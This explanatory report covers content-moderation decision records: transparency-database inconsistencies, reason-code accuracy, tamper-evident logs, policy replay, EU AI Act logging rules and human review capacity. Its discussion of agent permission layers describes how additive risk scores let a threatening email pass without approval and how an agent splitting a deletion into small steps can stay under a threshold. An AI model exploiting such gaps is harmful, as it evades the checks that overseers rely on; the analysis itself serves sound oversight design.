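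X has filed only decisions about illegal content since the database opened. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci gave its statements the lowest possible score for quality, yet its transparency report was among the best of the eight, so an auditor who read only the report would have formed a very good impression of X. The researchers suspect that separate teams produce the statements and the report.

The automation field has the longest history of contradictions. In its report for autumn 2023, X described 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts as automated. In the database, it marked every statement as not automated and as decided on the day the content appeared. X could hardly have made hundreds of thousands of same-day decisions by hand. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals were automatic, compared with 95% in the database, although the two periods overlapped only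 partly.

In its 2023 report, Meta counted about 94% of Facebook's removals as automatic, but it marked nearly all of its statements in the database "partially automated" and none "fully automated". The mismatch may come from how Meta defines these terms. Trujillo and colleagues think Meta may have chosen "partially automated" because people check the accuracy of its tools, but they disagree with that choice because nobody is involved in the individual removal. Meta still filed no decisions as "fully automated" in late 2025.

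This ambiguity affects the Commission's overview, which gives the share of fully automated decisions as 43%. Facebook and Instagram filed about 237 million statements in the second half of 2025. If their volume has stayed the same and all of these decisions were in fact fully automated, the true share would be about six percentage points higher. The invented service could avoid the ambiguity by recording, for each case, whether a person reviewed it before the action, afterwards, or not at all.

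Outsiders can find contradictions like these, but they can't see which record is right. An independent auditor with access to the company's internal systems could check by drawing 500 decisions from the internal log and looking for each in the database, then drawing 500 from the database and looking for each in the log. The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for independent audits, but KPMG (2026) had to leave the marketplace Temu and the adult site XNXX.com out of its comparison of audit reports because neither had published one by December 2025.

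### How OpenAI used the codes for ChatGPT

It's unclear whether any of this applies to a chatbot, because Article 17 covers hosting services and legal scholars disagree about how to classify search engines and chatbots. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and lets them create and share custom versions, called GPTs. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some parts of Claude.ai as covered. So if the invented service only blocked the message about Friday, the user might have no right to a statement of reasons. He would have a stronger claim if it suspended his account over the message.

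OpenAI publishes yearly reports under the DSA. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and its search function, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The counts are in separate tables, available through OpenAI's page *Trust & transparency*. The tables follow the EU's template, so OpenAI had to fit its decisions into categories that the EU wrote mainly for platforms and shops.

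OpenAI added a note on the kind of content involved where it used KEYWORD_OTHER, and where the cases under one keyword also belonged under another. The notes make the residual code much more useful to a person reading the tables. They are less useful to software comparing hundreds of companies, because each company words its notes differently.

Some codes don't mean what their names suggest. For example, OpenAI sometimes warns users before taking other action, and it reports these warnings as "Provision of the service Suspension". A reader who took this label literally would conclude that OpenAI had suspended users' service when it had only sent them a message. The database's list of restrictions has no value for a warning, so OpenAI probably chose the closest one available.

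Notices from users have a similar problem. OpenAI files each one under the category the user chose, even when its reviewers later find a different violation or none. If 100 people report a GPT for scams and the reviewers find that it breaks the rules on impersonation, the table still shows 100 notices under scams. OpenAI explains this in the cover letter, but someone who downloads only the tables could easily miss it.

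The response times for whole categories can also mislead, because OpenAI takes the median of the keywords' medians and ignores how many notices each keyword had. Suppose one keyword has 1,000 notices with a median of one hour, and another has two notices with a median of 99 hours. OpenAI would report 50 hours for the category, although it dealt with at least half of the notices within about an hour.

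In its report, Anthropic describes the template's format as "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai and says it filled in the template as far as was practicable. Both companies have a point, because the template has no obvious place for a chatbot's most common safety decision, declining to write something.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to pay for independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. It is not yet settled how far these duties extend beyond the search function to ordinary chat.

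### Codes that vary but are false

The codes on individual decisions can be wrong even when the list has no overlaps, a small residual and clear definitions. The calculation in bits doesn't detect this. If the invented service assigned each decision one of 17 codes at random, the result would still be the full 4.1 bits per decision. An auditor wants to know how much the code reveals about the actual ground for the decision, which information theory calls mutual information. The 4.1 bits is only an upper limit on this quantity, which is zero for random codes.

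A platform can use a wide variety of reason codes and still apply them inaccurately. In the first 100 days of the database, X included a keyword in every statement and used 17 different keywords, more than any other social media platform. But it also marked 99.8% of the affected content as synthetic media, the label for things like AI-generated images, which doesn't fit the violations in its own report.

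Pressure to use the residual code less can make this worse. If managers at the invented service tell reviewers to keep OTHER below 2%, some reviewers will file unclear cases under THREAT because it is the nearest code. The records then look more specific but are less accurate. A company should therefore never report the share of cases filed under its residual code without some measure of coding accuracy.

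The simplest way to check reason codes is to have a second reviewer code a sample of cases without seeing the first code. If the two codes match in 190 of 200 cases, the coding is at least consistent. But two reviewers with the same training can make the same mistake. For automatic decisions, reviewers can only judge whether the code fits the message, not whether it was the actual reason for the decision, so staff would also have to rerun the rule to see whether it produces the same code.

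Appeals provide another check because the people affected flag possible errors. According to the Commission's figures, users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. This isn't the error rate for all decisions, since people mostly contest those they think are wrong. Reversal rates are more informative when a company breaks them down by code. If users win 4% of their appeals against blocks coded SPAM and 45% of those against blocks coded THREAT, an auditor can start by reading the THREAT cases.

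## Decision records and replaying a decision under another version

To rerun rule V-2 on the message about Friday, staff need the score, the limits that applied that evening and preferably the message itself. So far, the invented service's record has only the policy version, rule, action and reason code. An auditor needs eleven fields to reconstruct the decision.

| Field | Message about Friday | What an auditor loses without it |
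|---|---|---|
| Time | 13 October 2026, 21:14 UTC | Which Friday the user meant, and whether it had passed when somebody read the case |
| Input, or a hash of it | The message and the conversation before it | The means to score or judge the message again, or to check a copy of it |
| Policy version | 3 | The text that the service had to apply |
| Rule | V-2 | The condition that led to the action |
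| Classifier version | 12 | Whether a different score today comes from retraining |
| Score | 0.72 | How close the case was to another outcome |
| Threshold | Review from 0.6, block above 0.9 (set 5) | Why a score of 0.72 led to a review |
| Reason code | THREAT_INTENT_UNCLEAR | The ground, and a count of similar cases |
| Action | Escalate | What the service did |
| Reviewer | None yet | Whether a person decided, and who could explain the decision |
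| Later changes | None | Whether the decision still stands |

The service should store every field, even those an auditor could normally work out from the time of the decision. Companies often introduce changes gradually. If the service tried new limits on a tenth of its users that week, the time alone wouldn't show which limits applied to a given user.

The input has to be everything the classifier received. If classifier 12 scored the last ten messages together, the sentence about Friday may score quite differently by itself.

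### The log of a policy engine

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that other software queries for decisions, such as whether an employee may open a file. OPA's *Decision Logs* documents what the engine can store for each decision. In the sample entry, a client requests to read a page called "/salary/bob" and OPA returns "true". The entry contains the request, the result, the time, the client's address and the revision of the policy that OPA used. It also has a unique decision ID, which OPA returns to the requesting software. If that software passes the ID on to a user, the user can quote it in a complaint.

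OPA can also list the rules that applied, if those rules have identifiers. It has no dedicated field for a score, threshold or reviewer, but the invented service could put the score, thresholds and classifier version in the input field, which accepts any data. The reviewer's decision comes later, so it needs a separate entry.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, propose a similar log for tool calls, the actions (such as overwriting a file) that a script or an AI agent asks other software to carry out. Each entry includes a rationale and a hint on how to fix the problem. Their sample entry records a risk score of 0.71 and a decision to send the call to a person for approval. It doesn't include the threshold or a policy version, so an auditor couldn't tell whether 0.71 was just over the limit or far above it.

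A log can also be incomplete because operators configured it that way. OPA lets them write rules that drop certain decisions from the log, and one example in its documentation drops every permitted request of a particular kind. Operators can also cap the number of entries per second, and OPA discards the excess.

Replay also needs records of allowed messages. If the invented service logged only blocks and reviews, a replay could find blocked messages that a new version would allow, but it would miss every allowed message that the new version would block, so a much stricter policy would look harmless in the test.

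### Protecting the log against later edits

Suppose the service allowed a different threat, the writer carried it out, and an employee then changed the stored action from "allow" to "escalate". An auditor reading the log would conclude that the filter had worked and a reviewer had been too slow.

One way to protect the log is to have another team or company store it, and to let the people who run the filter add entries but not change or delete them. OPA supports this arrangement because it can send its log to a remote server, and it retries failed uploads. Some storage systems also block all changes until a fixed date, even by administrators.

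A hash chain makes edits to the log visible because every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. An insider with full control of the log could recompute every hash from there on, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. An auditor who received the hash on the evening of 13 October would notice any later change to the entries up to that point.

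Corrections then have to be new entries. When a reviewer decides the case about Friday, the service leaves the original entry unchanged and adds a new one that refers to it.

None of this helps if the service wrote a false entry or left one out. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a count of requests from another source. Billing records could provide one, because a company that charges developers per request has to count them.

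### Reproducing an old decision

Staff mainly use replay to check a record by rerunning the old case under the same version, to test a proposed version on past cases, or to run a new version alongside the live one without acting on its decisions.

Staff can reproduce an old decision in two ways. The first is to apply V-2 with threshold set 5 to the stored score of 0.72, which must give "escalate". This only compares numbers, so any other result means that the record or the software is wrong. The second is to run the message through the classifier again, which also tests the score. This can fail for several reasons other than an error.

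A model can give different results when it runs on the same message again. A guard that writes out its reasoning may choose different words each time and reach a different verdict. Even a classifier that returns only a number can give slightly different scores when the hardware adds up numbers in a different order. Suppose staff run classifier 12 on the message 20 times and get scores between 0.69 and 0.75. With limits of 0.6 and 0.9, the service would send the message to a reviewer every time, but with a limit of 0.7, the action would differ between runs.

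A related problem in Open Policy Agent (OPA) is that some rules call functions whose results can change, such as a request to another server. OPA's log can record the inputs and outputs of these functions for debugging and "decision replay". But if an entry is too large to upload, OPA removes this information and sends the rest, so an exact replay may no longer be possible.

The classifier may also be gone. A company can archive the weights of its own model, but a supplier can retire a classifier that the company rents. Staff could score the message with the successor, but that wouldn't reproduce the old decision.

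If the service has deleted the message, staff can still check whether 0.72 should have led to a review, but not whether 0.72 was the right score for the message.

A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence that somebody falsified a record. If 40 of 500 old decisions come out differently when replayed, and all 40 scores were close to a limit, ordinary variation is the likely cause. If those scores were far from any limit, the mismatches would need another explanation.

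### Testing version 4 on past cases

The invented service drafts version 4 of its policy, which explicitly forbids veiled threats. It pairs this version with threshold set 6, under which V-2 blocks messages above 0.7 instead of 0.9. The service also adds an exclusion for users who mention a legal claim, such as unpaid wages, to spare people with genuine grievances.

The message about Friday mentions no such claim. Its score of 0.72 is above the new limit, so the service would now block it without a reviewer reading it first. This doesn't make the original escalation a mistake, because version 4 did not apply on 13 October.

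Staff replay 10,000 stored cases under version 4 and compare the final outcomes (allowed or blocked, after any review). Where version 4 would still send a case to a reviewer, they assume the reviewer would decide as before. People then use the text of version 4 to label a sample of the new blocks and a sample of the new permissions. They find 60% of the sampled blocks and 80% of the sampled permissions correct.

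| Outcome under version 4 | Cases | Estimated right | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9,600 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Newly blocked | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Newly allowed | 100 | 80 | 20 |

There are only two final outcomes, so whenever the new one is wrong, the old one was right. The estimated net gain is

180 + 80 − 120 − 20 = 120 correct decisions

or 1.2% of all cases. This is the same subtraction of regressions from fixes that LEDGER uses for its playbooks.

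The total doesn't show that version 4 catches more threats but also blocks more harmless messages. It stops 180 real threats that version 3 missed and misses 20 that version 3 stopped, a net gain of 160. It also blocks 120 harmless messages that used to pass and allows 80 that used to be blocked, so 40 more harmless messages are blocked overall. If the service considers a wrongly blocked message more than four times as bad as a missed threat, version 4 is worse than version 3. I doubt many people would weigh the errors that way for threats of violence, but they might for swearing.

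The labels also depend on version 4 being the right standard. Some of the 180 new blocks could count as errors under the text of version 3. The figure of 120 therefore estimates how well the new rules carry out the new policy, but it doesn't measure whether that policy is good, which needs a separate argument.

### How far to trust the 120

The percentages come from samples, so the net gain is uncertain. If p is the share of new blocks that are right and q the share of new permissions that are right,

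net gain = 300 × (2p − 1) + 100 × (2q − 1)

An error in p has a large effect, because each percentage point changes the result by six decisions. A percentage point of q changes it by two. With n labels for the new blocks and m for the new permissions, the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is roughly

√(600² × p(1 − p)/n + 200² × q(1 − q)/m)

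With 50 labels from each group, the standard error is about 43. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the net gain is probably between 36 and 204. The true range is slightly narrower because the samples make up a large share of both groups. With only 20 labels from each group, the range would be about −14 to 254, so version 4 might make the service worse.

Staff can reduce the estimate's margin from 84 to about 73 without labelling more cases if they take 80 of their 100 labels from the new blocks and 20 from the new permissions. A larger sample would not correct errors made by labellers who misread the policy.

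Staff also need to check a sample of the 9,600 unchanged cases, because both versions can be wrong about the same message. Badhe and Tiwari count this outcome separately as a "miss". If staff check 200 unchanged cases and find ten wrong, that suggests about 480 errors in the whole group, four times the net gain.

Rare but serious errors are harder to find. If three of the unchanged cases are credible death threats that both versions allow, a random sample of 200 has about a 94% chance of containing none of them. Staff would be more likely to find such errors if they added cases with scores just below 0.6, where a missed threat is more likely.

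"Unchanged" also refers only to the outcome. If a reviewer blocked the message about Friday under version 3, it would be among the 9,600, although under version 4 nobody would have read it before it was blocked. The service should therefore also count the cases in which the rule, the reason code or the kind of decision-maker changes.

### What a replay leaves out

Replays can test much larger changes than a new threshold. Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded tool calls under five sets of rules, ranging from no enforcement to very strict enforcement. They deliberately made 20% of the eligible calls unsafe or invalid, simulated faults such as timeouts, and fixed the random choices so that others could repeat the test.

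The strictest rules blocked 68.1% of the inserted unsafe actions, but the share of tasks completed fell to 6.7%, from 35.6% without enforcement. Under the second-strictest rules, 59.7% of the unsafe actions were blocked and 13.3% of tasks were completed. Each set of rules was tested in 45 runs, so the two completion rates presumably represent three and six completed runs, which is little evidence about which set is better. It is much clearer that strict rules reduce task completion overall.

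The share of leaked secrets detected was 87.5% under all five sets because the researchers deliberately used the same detector throughout. This is good practice for a service too, because a service that changes both the classifier and the threshold in one replay can't tell which of them caused a new block.

Sigdel and Baral measured their policy layer under controlled conditions, with simulated tools and no need for a language model. Replaying recorded calls also can't show how a caller would react to a new block. A live agent might read the hint on how to fix its request and succeed on the second attempt. Users may likewise respond to a blocked message by rephrasing it, explaining themselves or leaving, and the old log contains none of these reactions.

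### Running a new version silently

In a silent trial, often called shadow mode, the service runs both versions on live messages but acts only on the old version's decisions. It might do this with version 4 for two weeks in November. The man writing about Friday would still get a human review, and the log would also record version 4's decision to block, which never took effect.

A silent trial uses current messages, so it covers slang and tricks that appeared after the stored cases were recorded. It also shows whether the new version is fast enough under real load. The service pays for extra computing during the trial, and it has to mark the silent decisions clearly, because otherwise an auditor may count thousands of blocks that no user experienced.

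A silent trial also can't capture users' reactions, because users never see the new decisions. If version 4 would have blocked the third message of a conversation, the trial's results for the fourth and fifth are partly hypothetical, since the user might never have written them. The usual next step is to apply the new version to a small share of users and watch their appeals. If the change stops sending possible threats to human review, the service should run the silent trial first, because an error in a live test could leave somebody in danger.

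### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must cover events relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications and to monitoring the system in use.

The Act is much less specific about which fields a log must contain. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list does not include a policy version, score or threshold.

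Article 19, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

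The EU AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The second covers products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components, if they need an outside assessment.

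Filtering threats doesn't by itself put a general chat service on the list, but its usage policy could make it high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes those uses. So if version 4 of the invented policy dropped a ban on screening job applicants, the whole service could fall under the logging duties. The guidelines are a draft and are not binding.

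None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. It did not change the text of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A company could therefore run an old high-risk system for years without these logs, and companies and regulators will probably dispute whether retraining a classifier is a significant design change.

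The same regulation lets the AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain data it needs to check their compliance. The Office has five years to penalise an infringement, but the minimum retention period for logs is six months. Unless the Office issues an order in time, the evidence may be gone long before the five years end.

### Keeping messages or deleting them

A service that keeps every message can replay old decisions, so a user who appeals doesn't have to rely on a reviewer's memory. The service can also look for patterns that no single case reveals, such as a classifier that gives higher threat scores to people writing in a particular dialect.

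Deleting the text protects people from what others could do with it. The man may have written about his boss in a bad moment and never thought of hurting anyone. If the service keeps the sentence for five years, a hacker could publish it, a curious employee could read it, or his former boss's lawyers could demand it in the dispute over his wages. Most users whose messages a filter checks have done nothing wrong, and they face the same risks if their messages are kept.

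A reasonable compromise is to store the text separately from the other fields and delete it sooner. Sigdel and Baral's format shows how this could work, because their sample entry refers to a file's contents instead of including them. The service could delete undisputed messages after the appeal deadline, keep disputed ones until it has decided the appeals, and keep the versions, scores and actions for longer. Frequent silent trials would also reduce the need for old messages, since staff can label a sample within days and then keep only the counts.

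A decision record should show what has been removed from it. When OPA's operators remove a password from a log entry, for example, the entry lists that field as erased. Operators can remove or alter the input and the result in this way, but not the time or the policy revision.

Many services could keep a hash of a user's message after deleting the message itself. If the user later produces a copy with a matching hash, the match shows, for practical purposes, that the copy is the text the service processed. A mismatch proves little, since even an extra space in the copy would change the hash. The service should hash the message and the operator's hidden instructions separately, because the user can't reproduce a single hash of both.

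A service can store a message's hash in a hash chain in place of the text, then delete the message without breaking the chain. But a classifier can't score the message from its hash, and the hash doesn't prove that the score was right. By itself, the hash also doesn't show when the service made the entry.

Hashing also does not make a short message anonymous. Someone who suspects the man can hash thousands of likely sentences about a boss and a Friday and look for a match in the log. The service can prevent this by adding a secret key to the computation, but whoever holds the key can still test guesses. If the service destroys the key, the man can no longer prove what he wrote.

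## How cases reach human reviewers

The reviewer field in the decision record for the message about Friday still contains "None yet". The user wrote at 21:14 UTC on Tuesday 13 October, so a reviewer has a little over two days to read the message before Friday begins. Rule V-2 sends the message to a person but doesn't specify how soon that person reads it or what they can do about it.

Escalation to human review is different from blocking and from automatic second checks. A block stops a message without involving a person, although a service can block a message and also send the account to a reviewer. In an automatic second check, another model examines what a classifier has flagged, as when OpenAI's small classifiers pass content to Safety Reasoner. This is quick and cheap, but no person has read the content, so the record shouldn't call the case "reviewed".

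Users file appeals after a decision. The man can appeal if the service blocks his message, but if the service allows it, his former boss can't, because he doesn't know the message exists. If the classifier is unsure, escalation is about the only check that protects the former boss.

Some AI agents ask for human approval before they act. The person who answers is usually the user or a colleague rather than a safety reviewer. They decide whether the agent should go ahead, not whether somebody broke the rules.

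People also read chats for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. One of these readers might come across a threat, but this would count as an escalation only if they passed it to a reviewer.

### Seven design choices

A company that escalates cases has to make at least seven choices. This table shows them for the invented service.

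| Choice | Setting for rule V-2 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A threat score from 0.6 to 0.9 |
| What the reviewer sees | The whole conversation and earlier flags on the account, but not the score at first |
| What the reviewer may decide | Allow, block, suspend the account or pass the case to a senior reviewer |
| Time limit | Four hours |
| What happens meanwhile | The service holds its answer and tells the user that a person will read the message |
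| Second reviewer | For every suspension, and for every reversal of an automatic one |
| Return to the rules | Reviewers give each decision a reason code, and staff examine the codes every month |

Reviewers never see cases that the trigger misses. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI had people who could investigate such cases, but nothing sent the cases to them, and the company did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were.

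The decision in a case like the one about Friday can depend on how much of the conversation the reviewer sees. The threat is probably a figure of speech if the man's earlier messages are about unpaid wages and a tribunal hearing, but probably not if he has been asking when his former boss leaves the office. A reviewer who sees only the one sentence has to guess. Showing the reviewer more of the conversation gives the man less privacy, since the rest may cover his debts or his marriage.

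Holding the answer is the most debatable setting in the table. It stops the model from helping with an attack, but a furious user may be worse off waiting four hours for a reply than getting a calm one right away. The service could instead let the model answer and hold back only practical help, such as finding an address. A hold also needs a rule for what happens when the four hours run out. If the service then releases the answer automatically, a slow review team can let through answers it would have blocked.

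### OpenAI's review process

According to OpenAI's description from April 2026, detection is automatic and uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which can recognise copies of known files. These tools analyse users' behaviour as well as what they write.

When the tools flag an account or a conversation, trained staff assess the exchange itself, the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. OpenAI limits their access to user information, and they work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. A reviewer can dismiss the case, lower its priority, pass it on for more detailed human review, or find a violation or signs that the user may carry out violence.

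Whether a message breaks the policy and whether its writer is dangerous are separate questions. The man may have broken the ban on threats even if he was only venting. Someone else who means to kill somebody may politely ask for a street map and an office's closing time without breaking any rule. A record that contained only "violation" or "no violation" would not show whether the writer might be dangerous.

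OpenAI sends cases with indicators of serious real-world harm to an in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria that OpenAI doesn't list. Such criteria are normally a fixed set of questions that every investigator must answer, which makes their conclusions easier to compare. Only a limited subset of cases reaches this stage, and OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones.

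If the staff find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the case "to confirm the outcome". OpenAI's description does not specify whether the appeal goes to someone who had no part in the ban, so the review may not be independent.

The process has apparently grown since August 2025, when OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described "specialized pipelines" that led to a small team authorized to ban accounts. The newer description separates contextual review from in-depth investigation, though OpenAI may have had both before it wrote about them.

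OpenAI's plans for chat privacy could make human review harder. During its dispute with The New York Times over access to users' chats, the company announced that it would build fully automated detection and that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, highly vetted team. It is also developing encryption that would make chats inaccessible to everyone but the user, including OpenAI. Reviewers need to read a message and the conversation around it, so either the encryption will have an exception for escalated cases or reviewers will have much less context than they do now.

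Parental alerts also go through human review. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them in rare cases when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these safeguards had failed. An alert can fail because the classifier missed the message, a reviewer dismissed it, or nobody read it in time. Each failure needs a different fix, but a parent who receives no alert can't tell which one occurred.

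OpenAI's April description does not give the number of reviewers, the number of flags or the share of flags that reviewers dismiss. It explains what should happen to the message about Friday but gives no time limit for any stage, so a reader cannot tell whether this would happen before Friday.

### What Anthropic and Google have published

Anthropic has written more about how its software finds patterns across many conversations than about how a reviewer handles a single one. In 2025 it told users that its staff can't read their conversations by default, unless a user chooses to send a chat as feedback or Anthropic needs to enforce its usage policy. In those cases, only designated safety staff may read the conversations, and only when their work requires it. Anthropic could keep flagged messages for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven, so after two years an auditor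 might have only the scores.

Google's documentation for Gemini API developers described a different trigger in 2025. Software scanned prompts and answers for violations, and authorised staff might review a developer's project by hand if it kept showing suspicious activity. Google stored the text for 55 days for this purpose. Looking for patterns across a project is a sensible way to catch someone who runs a spam business. But if one user of an app with 50,000 users wrote the message about Friday, it would probably never stand out, and the app's developer would have to catch it.

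Neither company's description gave a time limit or the number of reviewers. Outsiders can therefore compare who may read a flagged chat at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to some extent why, but not how well each company reviews flagged chats.

### Approval before an agent acts

With agents, the trigger is usually the risk of the action. In the permission layer that Sigdel and Baral propose for tool calls, the software can allow a call, refuse it, change it (for example by removing a password from the output) or ask a person. To decide when to ask, Sigdel and Baral add up three risks:

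risk = w₁ × tool + w₂ × arguments + w₃ × context

The tool is the kind of action, such as deleting a file, and the arguments are its details, such as which file to delete. The context can include the system the agent is working on and what it has already done. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts, and a person must approve the call if the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. These numbers are invented.

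| Action | Tool | Arguments | Context | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one file in a test folder | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.08 | Goes ahead |
| Delete a whole folder on a live server | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.89 | Asks a person |
| Email the former boss a threat | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.54 | Goes ahead |

The last row shows the weakness of adding risk scores. The text of the email has the highest possible risk, but the arguments can contribute at most 0.3 to the total, and sending email is an ordinary action. The agent therefore sends the threat without asking anyone. Giving arguments more weight would help here, but the agent would also ask about harmless actions more often.

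A better solution is to use fixed rules alongside the score. Sigdel and Baral's sample policy requires approval whenever an agent tries to delete a folder and everything in it, whatever the total score. The invented service could add a rule that the agent can't send a message the threat classifier scores above 0.6 until a person has read it.

Including earlier actions in the context is useful because an agent can split one large action into many small ones. If an agent deletes 500 files one at a time, each deletion may look harmless. If the context score rises with each deletion, the total eventually reaches the threshold, although some of the files are gone by then.

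If the person refuses, the software returns an error to the agent. Sigdel and Baral's algorithm doesn't specify what happens if the person never answers, so anyone who builds such a system has to add a time limit and a default, which should be refusal for irreversible actions.

They recommend asking for approval only for high-risk actions, because approvals reduce the number of completed tasks and burden the people who give them. This is plausible, but their experiment barely tests it. Only the strictest rules included approvals, and under those rules they recorded 0.022 approvals per task over 45 runs, or one request in total. The approvals were also simulated. The strictest rules blocked slightly more unsafe actions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.25), and one request can't explain much of it.

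A simulation can't show how people respond to the fiftieth request of the day. A user who has approved 49 harmless file changes may well approve the deletion of a folder without reading the request.

### How many reviewers a service needs

Suppose the invented service's classifiers flag 10,000 messages a day. A slower and more accurate model checks them and clears 90%, which leaves 1,000 for people. A reviewer spends five minutes on a case and six hours a day reading, which makes 72 cases. The service needs

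1,000 / 72 ≈ 13.9

or 14 reviewers every day. As threats also arrive at weekends and people work five days out of seven, that means about 20 employees, before holidays and illness.

Fourteen reviewers can read 1,008 cases a day, eight more than arrive on an average day. If 1,032 cases arrive one Monday, 24 are left over, and the team needs three average days to clear them. A team sized for the average load is therefore late much of the time.

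Suppose the number of flags doubles and the service hires no more reviewers. The second model still clears 90% of them, so 2,000 cases a day reach reviewers who can read only 1,008. The backlog grows by 992 a day.

| Days since flags doubled | Backlog | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 992 | 1 day |
| 4 | 3,968 | 4 days |
| 7 | 6,944 | 7 days |
| 30 | 29,760 | 30 days |

If the flags doubled on Saturday 10 October and reviewers take cases in order of arrival, nobody reads the message about Friday until Saturday 17 October, a day too late. The four-hour limit doesn't prevent this because it doesn't add reviewers. The backlog also harms people with wage claims, because the service holds their answers for days.

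The service has several ways to handle the extra cases, each with a drawback. It could hire another 14 reviewers per day, but they need training first. It could set the second model to clear 95% of flags, which would bring the number of cases back to 1,000, but the additional messages cleared would be the ones the model was least sure about. Reviewers could spend two and a half minutes on each case, but they would have to skip most of the conversation.

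Sorting by urgency is the best quick fix. Reviewers should see a message that names a day this week before one with a higher score and no date. But sorting doesn't reduce the number of cases. While 992 cases a day go unread, those at the bottom of the list will never reach a person, so the service has to decide whether to allow or block them. It should record these as automatic decisions.

The second model also clears some real threats without anyone noticing. If only 0.1% of the 9,000 messages it clears every day are real threats, it misses nine a day. One reviewer could look for them by reading 72 randomly chosen cleared messages a day, but would find a real threat only about once every two weeks. At that rate, it would take months to get a decent estimate of the error rate.

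The Pulitzer Center investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* suggests that a tiny group at OpenAI has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. A woman named Sarah felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

At the invented service's speed, 100 reviewers would need about 139 days to read one million messages. A tiny group can't have read millions of messages with any care, so either software filtered out nearly all of them or people skimmed. This is compatible with OpenAI's description, which covers what reviewers do once they reach a case. A process can have sensible stages and still be too slow, and without figures for waiting times, outsiders have to rely on accounts from people who worked there.

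### How reliable reviewers are

Even reviewers with enough time may not reach the same decision. In HateXplain, one of the datasets on which Badhe and Tiwari tested their playbooks, three crowd workers labelled each post. Mathew and colleagues, who published the dataset in 2021, measured the workers' agreement at 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Trained reviewers with written guidance would presumably agree more often, but they would still have to interpret sentences like the one about Friday.

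A second reviewer catches many individual mistakes. If two reviewers are each right in 90% of cases and their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 18% of cases and make the same mistake in 1%. But reading all 1,000 cases twice and the 180 disagreements a third time takes 31 reviewers instead of 14. Mistakes are also rarely independent when both reviewers had the same training. It makes more sense to use second reviewers for the decisions that do the most damage if wrong.

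Reviewers also tend to follow the automated system's judgment. The best evidence comes from medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias*, reviewed studies of people using computer advice and found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Doctors are highly trained and usually know the patient's history, so a reviewer with five minutes to read a stranger's chat probably has less reason than a doctor to trust their own judgment over a score.

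This is why the invented service hides the score at first. The reviewer reads the conversation and enters a provisional decision before seeing the score of 0.72. The score is still useful, because a reviewer who was about to allow a message with a score of 0.89 may want to read it again. Second reviewers should also decide before they see their colleague's decision.

Workload also matters because people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a bit like baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many such misses were hasty answers, which people caught if they could correct themselves.

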